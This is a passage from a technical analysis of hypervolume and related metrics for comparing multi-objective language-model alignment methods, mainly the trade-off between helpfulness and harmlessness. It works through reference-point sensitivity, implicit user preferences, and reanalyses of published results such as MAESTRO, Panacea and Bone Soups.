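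Objectives are also more likely to overlap when there are more of them. If four scores track helpfulness and one tracks harmlessness, the permissive set in the earlier comparison has a hypervolume of 0.326 and the cautious set 0.045. The permissive set's hypervolume is now about seven times the cautious set's, up from about twice, although the models have not changed.

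## Whose preferences a hypervolume score represents

A score that ranks sets on the same front must weight each part of the front. Hypervolume's weights are implicit in its formula, which can be rewritten exactly as an average over imagined users. The rewritten form shows those users' preferences.

### An average over directions

Draw a straight line from the reference point into the dominated region, at an angle θ to the harmlessness axis. The line stays inside the region for some distance ρ(θ) and then leaves it for good, because every point between the reference point and a dominated point is dominated too. A thin wedge of angle dθ around the line has an area of ½ρ(θ)²dθ, like a narrow slice of a circle with radius ρ. Adding up the wedges from one axis to the other gives

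HV = ½ ∫ ρ(θ)² dθ, with θ running from 0 to π/2

Hypervolume is therefore π/4 times the average squared distance over all directions. The three models in the first worked example had a hypervolume of 0.55, so their average squared distance is 0.70.

Each direction can stand for a user who wants helpfulness and harmlessness in a fixed proportion. Write the direction as (λ_h, λ_s), where λ_h = sin θ and λ_s = cos θ. The line leaves a model's box as soon as either score runs out, so the model (h, s) takes this user a distance of

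min((h − r_h)/λ_h, (s − r_s)/λ_s)

The user picks the model that goes furthest. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, prove the general version for k objectives:

HV = c_k × average over λ of the largest value, over models a in A, of [minᵢ max(0, (aᵢ − rᵢ)/λᵢ)]ᵏ

The average gives equal weight to all directions with no negative component. The constant c_k is the volume of the part of a unit ball where every coordinate is positive, which is π/4 for two objectives and π/6 for three. Zhang and Golovin use the formula to estimate hypervolume from a random sample of directions. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same sampling method for training several language models at once to have a large joint hypervolume,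 though its experiments used few enough models that the hypervolume could be calculated exactly.

The imagined users have unusual preferences. They place no value on any surplus beyond the proportion they want. A user who wants equal parts of both qualities, measured from (0, 0), gets nothing more from a model at (0.6, 0.7) than from one at (0.6, 0.6). The power k also makes satisfaction grow faster than distance, so doubling a user's distance multiplies their satisfaction by four with two objectives and by eight with three.

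Squaring the distances favours unequal outcomes. Two users who each reach 0.5 contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, while two who reach 0.8 and 0.2 contribute 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, even though the total distance is the same. Under Zhao and colleagues' stronger fairness axiom, the equal outcome should score higher. Hypervolume still satisfies the weaker condition of equal regard, because swapping the two users' distances leaves the average unchanged.

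Hypervolume belongs to a family of scores that Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) describe in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*. Each score in the family takes the best value that a set offers each member of some population, then averages those values. The population determines what kind of diversity the score rewards, and Tu and colleagues see no clear-cut answer as to which population to use. They remark that researchers adopted the uniform weights of the R2 metric, another well-known score in the family, mostly out of convenience.

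### Users with minimum demands

More than one population of directions fits the same hypervolume rankings. Doubling every harmlessness score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it turns the direction at 45 degrees into one at 27 degrees from the harmlessness axis, so a population spread evenly before the change is uneven after it.

A second reading avoids this ambiguity. Suppose each user sets a minimum score for safety and another for helpfulness, and is satisfied if at least one model meets both. If these pairs of minimums are spread evenly over the rectangle between the reference point and the best possible scores, the share of satisfied users equals the hypervolume divided by the rectangle's area. Mukherjee and colleagues give this interpretation for scores between 0 and 1. A linear change of units multiplies the hypervolume and the rectangle's area by the same factor, so the share doesn't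 change.

Of the three evenly spaced sets on the quarter circle, U includes both ends of the front, K stops a full gap short of them and M stops half a gap short. With the reference point at the nadir, U meets 61.6% of the demands, K 69.3% and M 67.3%. No set could meet more than 78.5%, because the remaining demands lie beyond the front. U does badly because its safest model has a helpfulness of exactly 0 and its most helpful model has a safety of exactly 0, while practically everyone in this population wants more than 0 of both.

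Lowering the reference point adds users who care about only one objective. If the front runs from 0 to 1 on both scores and the reference point is at (−c, −c), some users will accept a helpfulness below 0. Every model on the front is helpful enough for them, so only harmlessness matters to them.

| c | Demands that depend on both scores | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Met by every model on the front |
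|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| 1/3 | 56% | 19% | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At c = 1, half the users care about only one quality and want as much of it as possible, so a distant reference point rewards sets that include the ends. A quarter of users are satisfied whatever the set contains.

Adding a poor model to the comparison also changes this population of users. The very unsafe model in the straight-front example moved the reference point to (−0.1, −1.2), which implies a population where 50% of users care only about helpfulness and 4% care only about harmlessness. The first group gets twelve times the weight of the second, though nobody running the comparison chose that weighting.

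Analysts rarely discuss whose preferences the reference point represents, though Tu and colleagues note that decision makers typically set such points according to their preferences. An analyst who takes c = 1 from another paper is in effect assuming what users prefer without asking them.

### Users who add up the scores

Many researchers assume a different kind of user, one who trades the objectives at a constant rate. With a preference vector (w_h, w_s), a model is worth w_h·h + w_s·s to this user. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, built a measure on such valuations for multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns by trial and error from several rewards. *Expected utility* is

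EU(A) = average over w of the largest value of w_h·h + w_s·s among the models in A

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives the usual version of expected utility, with uniformly distributed weights. No reference point is needed, because adding a constant to one objective raises the expected utility of every set by the same amount.

Adding a model to a set can raise the set's hypervolume without changing its expected utility. On the inward-bending front s = (1 − h)², a set containing only the two ends, (0, 1) and (1, 0), has zero hypervolume when the reference point is at the nadir. Adding a model at (0.3, 0.49) raises the hypervolume to 0.147, close to the most that any single addition could. Expected utility doesn't change, because for any user whose weights sum to one, the new model is worth at most 0.49 and the better of the two ends is worth at least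 0.50.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, conclude that hypervolume isn't applicable when users' utility is known to be linear. They also object that an extra model at the far end of a range that hardly anyone wants can raise hypervolume a lot, while a useful model close to existing ones adds little. They recommend measures based on users' utility instead. In the example, though, a hospital that needs a helpfulness of 0.25 and a harmlessness of 0.45 could use the model in the middle but not those at either end. Which score is right depends on whether users trade helpfulness for harmlessness at a fixed rate or have minimum standards for each. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that expected utility needs a good estimate of users' preferences.

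For U, K and M, linear users can be represented by unit-length weights (sin φ, cos φ), with the angles φ spread evenly. A model at angle θ on the quarter circle is worth cos(φ − θ) to a user at angle φ, so the value of the user's best model depends only on the angular distance to the nearest one. The last column instead uses evenly spread weights that sum to one.

| Set | Average utility by angle | Worst-served user by angle | Average utility, weights summing to one |
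|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.989 | 0.966 | 0.803 |
| K | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.802 |
| M | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.806 |
| Whole front | 1 | 1 | 0.812 |

The average user does not need a set that includes both ends of the front. M leaves them out and has the highest average in both populations, although the averages differ by only about half a percent. The order of U and K depends on the population. U is ahead when the weights sum to one, because this puts more users near the ends of the front. K has the largest hypervolume of the three when the reference point is near the nadir, but it serves its worst-off user least well, because users at either end are 18 degrees from the nearest model.

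Unlike hypervolume rankings, expected utility rankings can change when the units change. With uniform weights, the mirror-image cautious and permissive sets on the straight front both have an expected utility of 0.60. If the analyst doubles all the harmlessness scores, the cautious set gets 1.07 and the permissive set 0.77. Their hypervolumes remain tied as long as the reference point is rescaled in the same way. Anyone who reports expected utility therefore has to justify the scales, much as anyone who reports hypervolume has to justify the reference point.

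### The model a user actually gets

Hypervolume and expected utility both take a maximum over the models in the set, so using either one assumes that each user gets the model that suits them best. This is reasonable if users can try the models and choose. With a single adjustable model, users state a preference and get the behaviour that the matching setting produces, even if another setting would suit them better.

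Lee and colleagues use three measures that score the results the model produces for each preference. Let J(w) be the model's average scores when a user asks for preference w, and let u(w) = w·J(w) be the value of that result to that user.

- *Inner product* is the average of u(w) over the tested preferences.
- *Minimum scalarised return* is the lowest u(w).
- *Preference gap* is the highest u(w) minus the lowest, and smaller is better.

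Some papers use "expected utility" for a score based on the results a model gives for each requested preference. *C-MORL* (2024), for example, scores models that take a preference as input this way. The term can therefore mean different things in different papers, and one of those meanings assumes an ideal choice.

Suppose an adjustable model has three settings, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on helpfulness, and produces the three outcomes from the first worked example. The table compares three versions of its control. The first works as labelled. The second has its two end settings swapped, so users who ask for harmlessness get the most helpful behaviour and vice versa. The third has no effect and always gives the outcome (0.6, 0.7).

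| Control | Hypervolume | Expected utility with ideal choice | Inner product | Minimum scalarised return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Swapped | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| No effect | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Neither of the first two measures distinguishes a working control from a swapped one. The preference gap is smallest for a control that does nothing. Lee and colleagues warn of this and interpret the gap alongside the minimum return and the front.

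The minimum return is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect model returns less to some users than to others. On the quarter circle, it returns 1 at either end but only 0.71 at equal weights. The working control also does worst at equal weights, with 0.65, but no model in the set could do better for that user. *Maximal utility loss*, which Zintgraf and colleagues proposed along with expected utility, corrects for this by measuring the largest gap between the best return the true front offers a user and the return that user gets. Since nobody knows the true front, Hayes and colleagues suggest using the combined models of all the methods compared, which makes the loss depend on which methods are included.

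Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure *abandoned preference mass*, the share of preferences for which a method delivers less than 90% of a baseline's utility. They applied it to simulated robots trained with hindsight relabeling, which replaces the trade-off an agent was asked for with the one it achieved. Relabeling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and better in one. A modified version that kept most of the original request cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%. The share tracked the damage much more closely (a correlation of −0.73) than a count of the distinct trade-offs that the agents still offered (0.40). Some of that correlation is expected, because Bonin and colleagues calculate the share from the same results as the utility that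 defines the damage. The 90% threshold also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which most reward models don't have.

### Testing whether the control works

De las Heras Molins and colleagues test whether standard measures can detect a preference control that has no effect on behaviour. They want to measure what they call *controllability*, the degree to which changing the stated preference changes behaviour in the intended direction.

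The three games were Tetris, Snake and a battle arena, each with three objectives. Two kinds of agent ignored preferences: one used the same training method as the agent that saw them, and the other learned from a single combined reward. For each game, the researchers trained 30 agents of each kind from different random starting points and kept the best for the 30 tests. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the expected utility with ideal choice.

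| Game | Sees the preference | Same method, preference hidden | Single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 0.365; 1.690 | 0.345; 1.648 | 1.330; 2.307 |
| Snake | 1.021; 1.971 | 0.310; 1.762 | 1.168; 1.990 |
| Tetris | 0.428; 5.817 | 0.118; 5.706 | 0.127; 5.680 |

In two of the three games, an agent that ignores preferences ranks first on both measures. Such an agent's 30 results differ only by chance, but the hypervolume calculation still treats them as separate solutions.

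To measure control directly, de las Heras Molins and colleagues calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the score on that objective across the 30 tests. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought a higher score, and −1 means that it always brought a lower one. In Tetris, the correlations for the agent that saw the preference were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In Snake, they were 0.96 for avoiding death, −0.16 for eating food and −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, so putting more weight on eating remains mostly made the agent do it less. In the battle arena, the correlation for attacking towers was 0.06.

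The single-reward agent was better at two of the games, so these results don't show that hypervolume ranked the agents wrongly as players. A user might prefer a skilled agent that can't be adjusted to a mediocre one that can. When the training method was the same, the agent that saw the preference had the higher hypervolume in all three games. The study does show, however, that a high hypervolume is not evidence that the control works. Although it tested games rather than language models, this limitation comes from the formula, which uses the outcomes but not the requests that produced them.

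Rank correlation doesn't measure how much the scores change. A model whose harmlessness rises by a thousandth with each setting gets a perfect 1, although no user would notice the difference. Rank correlation therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of the size of the change.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unreliable model, one that comes close to the front only some of the time, can still have a high hypervolume. If three of eleven settings are excellent and the other eight are dominated, the eight have no effect on the score, but users who choose them get a poor model. The paper therefore also reports the proportion of settings that are undominated.

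### Preferences that nobody should serve

All of these measures rest on the assumption that serving more preferences is better, which is doubtful for safety. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to pay less tax, where a helpful but harmful answer suggests tax evasion. A model that gives such answers can be undominated because no safer model is as helpful, and every undominated model above the reference point raises the hypervolume.

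Suppose a very permissive fourth model, at (1.0, 0.05), joins the three in the worked example. With the reference point at (0, 0), it contributes a negligible 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the reference point's harmlessness coordinate drops to −1, the contribution rises to 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.105, while the middle model still contributes 0.16. An almost wholly unsafe model can therefore add substantially to the score when the reference point is far below the front on harmlessness.

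Measures based on linear users, who value a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, have the same problem, since a user with all the weight on helpfulness is best served by the most permissive model. Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness doesn't reliably fix this. On the straight front h + s = 1, where h is helpfulness and s is harmlessness, a user who puts 40% of the weight on harmlessness is still best served by the model that scores zero on it.

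One reply is to set the reference point's harmlessness coordinate at the lowest acceptable level, so that models below it add nothing to the score. This amounts to assuming that every user in the population demands at least that level. It favours one part of the front, but the analyst has chosen it openly and for a reason, which meets the first requirement for a fair score.

The drawback is that acceptable models near the floor also contribute almost nothing. In the worked example, the most helpful model is at (0.9, 0.3) and contributes 0.09 when the reference point is at zero. With a floor of 0.25 it contributes 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. With a floor of 0.30 it contributes nothing, although it meets the standard exactly and might be the model that a vetted security team needs.

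The floor also changes which sets score best. Suppose a developer can place three models on the straight front, with a harmlessness floor of 0.4 and the reference point's helpfulness coordinate at 0. The acceptable part of the front runs from h = 0 to h = 0.6, and the hypervolume is largest with models at h = 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. The most permissive of these has a harmlessness of 0.55, well above what the developer decided was safe enough. With eleven models, the most permissive would have a harmlessness of 0.45, so the unintended safety margin shrinks as the set grows.

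This happens because one number is used both to exclude models and to score the rest. An analyst can separate these jobs by first discarding every model below the floor and then placing the reference point some distance below the floor. In the example, with a reference point of (−0.3, 0.1), the best helpfulness levels for three acceptable models are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so the lowest is exactly at the floor.

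Even then, a floor on average harmlessness doesn't limit what a model does with any single request. If 1% of the test prompts ask for help with weapons, a model that complies with all of them and is otherwise perfectly safe has a safe share of 0.99. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a question about how to make a bomb, weighted 80% toward harmlessness and 20% toward helpfulness. A partly helpful answer to that question is unacceptable at any weighting. A pass-or-fail test at every setting suits such requests better than a place on the trade-off front.

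## How published comparisons of aligned models use hypervolume

Hypervolume comparisons can be misleading when the reference point is distant, a score is duplicated or a control does nothing. How much this affects published comparisons of language models depends on what the researchers measured, how far apart the methods were and where the reference point lay.

### Training models to have a large hypervolume

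In December 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues made hypervolume a training goal for language models. Unlike most alignment methods, their method, HaM (hypervolume maximisation method), needs the user's preference neither during training nor when the user asks a question. HaM trains five models together so that they jointly dominate as much score space as possible, and the user then picks one. The five share nearly all their parameters and differ only in the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next word.

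HaM learns from existing responses, each with a reward r_j between 0 and 1 on every objective j. A model's score on objective j is

L_j = average over the data of r_j(x, y) · log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the best possible score is 0. To get scores between 0 and 1, Mukherjee and colleagues replace L_j with (L_j + z)/z, or with 0 if that is negative. For two models with rescaled scores (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), HaM maximises

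a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ − min(a₁, b₁) · min(a₂, b₂)

which is the area of two boxes minus their overlap. With five models the formula has 31 terms, one for every possible group of models.

The constant z sets the reference point, because a model with L_j = −z gets a rescaled score of 0. Mukherjee and colleagues treat z as a parameter to tune. Their proof that small batches of data give a good estimate of the hypervolume requires z to be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative log-probability in the data, which could put the reference point far below the models. If the five models scored between −80 and −60 on an objective and z were 200, the reference point would be 120 below the worst model, or six times the range of their scores. At that distance, models at the ends of the front contribute far more to the hypervolume than those in the middle.

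HaM also spreads the models by the probability they assign to responses that somebody else wrote, whereas users care about the responses the models write themselves. Two models can assign clearly different probabilities to the same responses and still write answers with similar rewards. A response with zero reward adds nothing to the average score, so the objective discourages harmful text only indirectly, by raising the probability of other text.

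Mukherjee and colleagues judged the results by whether one method's plotted front dominated another's. They sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted each model's average rewards on each cluster as a point. They compared HaM with two other methods. One trains separate models on weighted sums of the objectives. The other, Rewards-in-Context (RiC), fine-tunes one model on responses labelled with their rewards and later states target rewards in the prompt. Over four tasks with three model setups each, HaM dominated the other method in 16 of 24 comparisons.

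Those 16 results hold for any reference point below the fronts, whereas a comparison of hypervolumes can depend on the reference point. But a user can't choose a cluster of prompts the way they can choose a model. Even a single model would have a front in these plots, because it would score lower on harmlessness for a cluster of risky questions than for a cluster of recipes. The extent of the plotted fronts therefore depends on the variety of both the prompts and the models.

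### Five methods on the same tests

Lee and colleagues provide the best material for judging hypervolume in practice, because they report it beside three other measures and over five random seeds. They compare five methods, all based on the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2-7B:

- *Rewarded Soups* merges single-objective specialists by averaging their parameters.
- *Bone Soups* trains its specialists on lopsided mixtures, here 70% of one objective and 30% of the other, and adjusts the merging proportions to match.
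- *RiC* is the method that Mukherjee and colleagues used as a rival to HaM.
- *Panacea* is Zhong and colleagues' single adjustable model.
- *MAESTRO* is Lee and colleagues' own single adjustable model. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the preference vectors towards those that the model currently serves worst.

Each method has eleven settings, and the reference point follows the tenth-of-the-range rule. In the table, a return is the value of a result to the user who requested it, and the inner product is the average return. Lee and colleagues report the lowest return and the gap between the lowest and the highest, so the highest return is the sum of the two. The ± figures are standard deviations over the seeds.

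| Objectives and method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness and helpfulness** | | | | |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.33 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.19 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| **Humour and helpfulness** | | | | |
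| Rewarded Soups | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.35 |
| Bone Soups | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 2.49 |
| RiC | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 2.26 |
| Panacea | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| MAESTRO | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 2.19 |
| **Summary quality and faithfulness** | | | | |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.68 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 ± 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.07 |
| RiC | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.08 |
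| Panacea | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 2.52 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 1.87 |

The first two pairs use prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. On both pairs, MAESTRO has the largest hypervolume, the best average return and the best result for the preference where it does worst. A user who cares about the average or the worst case would therefore also rank MAESTRO first.

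On harmlessness and helpfulness, however, MAESTRO's highest return for any user preference is lower than those of Bone Soups, Rewarded Soups and RiC. Lee and colleagues count MAESTRO's small gap between best- and worst-served preferences in its favour (1.16, against 2.00 for Bone Soups). But more than half of that difference arises because MAESTRO's highest return is 0.49 lower than Bone Soups'; the rest arises because its lowest return is 0.35 higher. MAESTRO seems to be stronger on compromises, while Bone Soups does better on at least one end of the trade-off.

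RiC and Panacea have almost the same hypervolume on humour and helpfulness, but RiC's returns range from −0.05 to 2.26 and Panacea's from 0.20 to 1.54. A developer who wants a strong specialist would choose RiC, while one who wants to avoid serving any user badly would choose Panacea.

On summarisation, Panacea has the smallest hypervolume and the highest inner product. Its return on the preference it serves best is 2.52, far above any other method's best, and its return on the preference it serves worst is the lowest of any method. A high score on one objective raises the average return however low the other score is, but it adds little area when the other score is close to the reference point, because hypervolume multiplies the two. The inner product also depends on the scores' scales. It adds the raw output of a faithfulness classifier to a summary score from a separate reward model, so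 it favours whichever varies more.

This task has little trade-off to measure. Lee and colleagues note that many of the settings are dominated by others. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, all of MAESTRO's results fell on a single point, and even eleven separately trained models spread out only slightly. The hypervolume of such a set measures how good one compromise is and almost entirely fails to measure spread.

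### How far the reference point would have to move

Readers can use the returns in the table to test some of the hypervolume rankings against a different reference point. A return is a weighted average of a model's two scores, so at least one score is as high as the return. Bone Soups' highest return on harmlessness and helpfulness is 2.41, so one of its settings scores at least 2.41 on one of them. When a user puts all the weight on one objective, the return is the score on that objective, so MAESTRO scores at most 1.92 on an objective that has all the weight. If each method scores highest on an objective when that objective has all the weight, Bone Soups' best score is at least 0.49 higher than MAESTRO's on harmlessness or on helpfulness.

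Lowering the reference point by a distance a on the other objective then adds at least 0.49a more to Bone Soups' hypervolume than to MAESTRO's, so MAESTRO's lead of 1.12 disappears by the time a reaches 2.3. The same calculation works wherever the method with the smaller hypervolume has the higher maximum return. Under this assumption, the distance in the last column is certain to reverse the order, though a smaller one might be enough.

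| Ranking by hypervolume | Lead | Extra reach of the trailing method | Shift that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: MAESTRO over Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: MAESTRO over Rewarded Soups | 1.80 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness: Panacea over RiC | 1.11 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| Humour and helpfulness: MAESTRO over Bone Soups | 1.89 | 0.29 | 6.5 |
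| Summary quality and faithfulness: Bone Soups over Panacea | 0.68 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

The box between the reference point and MAESTRO's best scores must have an area of at least 10.59, so if its sides are equal, each is at least 3.25 long. Subtracting the margin of a tenth leaves a range of about 3 on each objective, and 2.3 is roughly three quarters of that. Researchers in other fields have placed the reference point a full range below the nadir. Under Lee and colleagues' own rule, one extra entrant would move the reference point far enough if it scored 2.1 below the current worst on the relevant objective.

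MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness therefore depends on a fairly close reference point, and so does Panacea's lead over RiC. On humour and helpfulness, by the same estimate, the reference point would have to move more than two full ranges before Bone Soups overtook MAESTRO, so that lead looks safe against any usual choice. On summarisation, a shift of 1.5 on one objective would take Panacea from last place to first, although the areas there are so small that 1.5 may be large compared with the range of the scores.

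MAESTRO may still be a better method than Bone Soups on BeaverTails. Its advantages in average return and for the worst-served preference don't depend on a reference point, so they are better grounds for preferring it than the hypervolume is, as long as the assumptions behind those measures about what users want are correct.

### What other papers from 2026 report

Practice varies widely across three more papers from 2026. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main language model unchanged and trains a small reward model to steer the main model's choice of each next word. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the training process to tolerate a temporary loss on one objective when the others gain enough. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to find good ways to merge specialist models, with different proportions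 in each layer of the network.

| Paper | Objectives | Settings per front | Measures beside hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmlessness or humour against helpfulness; summary quality against faithfulness | 11 | Inner product, lowest return, gap between returns |
| Xie and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness; the same two with humour | 11 with two objectives, 36 with three | Inner product |
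| Tan and colleagues | Harmlessness or humour against helpfulness; all three | 6 with two objectives | Maximum spread, distance to a combined front, preference compliance |
| Kong and colleagues | Two or three, depending on the task | As many as survive the search | Two measures of user utility |

The comparisons also use different reference points. Tan and colleagues use the worst score on each objective across all their experiments, with no margin, so a setting with the worst harmlessness score in the comparison adds nothing to the hypervolume, however helpful it is. For six models on a straight front, Ishibuchi and colleagues' rule would put the point a fifth of the range below the worst scores. Kong and colleagues put theirs at −0.1 on every objective for all tasks, which is a margin of a tenth if the scores run from 0 to 1. Unlike Tan and colleagues' point, theirs does not move when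 someone adds a weak method to the comparison.

Tan and colleagues' main result probably doesn't depend on their choice of reference point. On BeaverTails, their method's hypervolume is about 32% larger than RiC's, and its maximum spread is 1.4, compared with 0.6 for RiC. A more distant reference point would probably increase the lead, because the extent of a front would then add more to its hypervolume.

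Their settings are less satisfactory. The weights on the first objective are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so no setting puts all the weight on one objective, and more of the weights are above 0.5 than below it. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, use three objectives, and 30 of their 36 preference vectors give zero weight to at least one of them. The amount that the resulting models add to the score could depend heavily on the reference point, as it does for models along the sides of a triangular front.

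Only some of the measures reported alongside hypervolume capture what it leaves out. Tan and colleagues' *preference compliance* is meant to test whether a model follows the requested weights. It is the average cosine similarity between the preference vector and the vector of scores, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They report values above 0.9 as evidence of precise control. However, a model that ignores the request and always scores the same positive amount on both objectives would have similarities of 0.78, 0.93, 1.00, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.78 to the six preference vectors. The average is 0.90, which is almost high enough to count as precise control.

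The inner product is more informative here. In Xie and colleagues' test on harmlessness and helpfulness, GenARM, which combines a separate reward model for each objective, has a hypervolume of 97.7. That is 10% more than the 88.7 of MOD, which mixes the next-word predictions of specialist models. Yet GenARM's inner product is 25% lower, at 1.78 against 2.36. GenARM may be producing good compromises that don't match the preferences of the users who receive them. This would fit Xie and colleagues' explanation that independently trained reward models can conflict when a system combines them.

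Xie and colleagues also describe their solutions as more evenly distributed than the baselines', which they say show clusters or gaps. They base this on the plots, and neither of their two metrics measures evenness. The difference would barely affect hypervolume.

Among these papers, Kong and colleagues' has the closest match between training and evaluation. Their search repeatedly keeps the candidate that adds the most hypervolume, and they then use hypervolume to compare the result with other methods, which gives their method an advantage on that score. They guard against overfitting by scoring each generation of candidates on a fresh sample of prompts. Their method also leads on both measures of utility, one based on the sum of the weighted scores and the other on the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable scores.

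Hypervolume assumes that users get the best model in the set for their preference, and their system makes this assumption more realistic. When a user states a preference, the system searches the finished set for the model with the highest utility under that preference, instead of merging specialist models in the stated proportions. Kong and colleagues estimate that merging in the stated proportions can lose up to 24.7% of the attainable utility on a summarisation task. For methods that merge this way, such as Rewarded Soups, a large hypervolume may reflect models that users would never receive by stating their preferences.

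### Large percentages with many objectives

Hypervolume gains also look larger as the number of objectives rises. Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea on three, four, five and ten qualities of a chat response, including humour, creativity and formality. They observed that its advantage over Rewarded Soups grew with the number of qualities and reached an order of magnitude with ten.

A volume in ten dimensions is a product of ten lengths, so small differences in each length compound. If two hypervolumes were cubes, the ratio of their sides would be the m-th root of the ratio of their volumes, where m is the number of objectives.

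| Number of objectives | Rewarded Soups | Panacea | Ratio of hypervolumes | Ratio of sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 1.28 |

Panacea's advantage along each objective is between 20% and 33%, and it is no larger with ten objectives than with four. The last ratio is only approximate, because real hypervolumes aren't cubes and 0.01 is heavily rounded. Still, most of the growth from 1.7 to 12 comes from multiplying a similar advantage across more objectives.

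### The same methods in a different order

Rankings don't carry over well from one paper to the next. Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea beat Rewarded Soups, a merging baseline, by 840 to 519. They tested on BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives and a model derived from Llama 2. Lee and colleagues used the same dataset, objectives and family of models, and found that Rewarded Soups beat Panacea by 8.79 to 7.72.

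The reference point can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking by inner product reverses too. Zhong and colleagues report 14.68 for Panacea and 8.59 for Rewarded Soups, while Lee and colleagues report 0.77 for Panacea and 0.98 for Rewarded Soups. The two teams used different reward models and different training code. Lee and colleagues had no implementation of Panacea that would run in their setting, so they wrote their own and tried three learning rates. Zhong and colleagues trained Rewarded Soups with the same settings as Panacea, which may not have been the best settings for Rewarded Soups.

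RiC's ranking also varies. Mukherjee and colleagues left Rewarded Soups out of their experiments, saying that RiC outperforms it. But in Lee and colleagues' results, RiC has a smaller hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on both BeaverTails tasks and a larger one on summarisation.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups' front collapsed when its specialists trained on the 60–40 mixture its designers recommended, so they used 70–30 instead. They also omitted one step of Bone Soups because the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Another method, MO-ODPO, produced only collapsed fronts in their setup, although its designers had reported a well-spread front with a larger model and longer training. Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to their setup and excluded the method from the main comparison.

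In all six papers, the new method comes out best overall. This is partly expected, since researchers rarely publish a method that loses. They also know their own method best and have more reason to tune it well. A standard deviation over seeds doesn't include the error from uneven tuning.

### Noise from training and testing

In Lee and colleagues' results, the standard deviation across training runs with different seeds is between 1% and 11% of the hypervolume. In the earlier examples, equal gaps along the curve lowered the hypervolume by at most half a percent, which is too little to detect in these data. If the hypervolume scores are unfair to any of the five methods, the likely cause is how the measure values extent.

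MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on the two BeaverTails tasks is nine or ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On summarisation, the two methods' average hypervolumes differ by 0.008 and MAESTRO's standard deviation is 0.111. That is a tie, although Lee and colleagues count it as a third task on which MAESTRO has the highest hypervolume. RiC and Panacea also tie on humour and helpfulness, where their hypervolumes differ by less than half a standard error, but their lowest returns differ by more than four standard errors.

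The other papers report less about variation between runs. Xie and colleagues give single figures in their results tables. Tan and colleagues give standard deviations for their main scores, but these measure variation between test prompts. A judge model gave their method an average of 7.49 ± 2.53 out of 10, compared with 7.03 ± 2.75 for the next-best multi-objective method. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can give a precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would reproduce the result.

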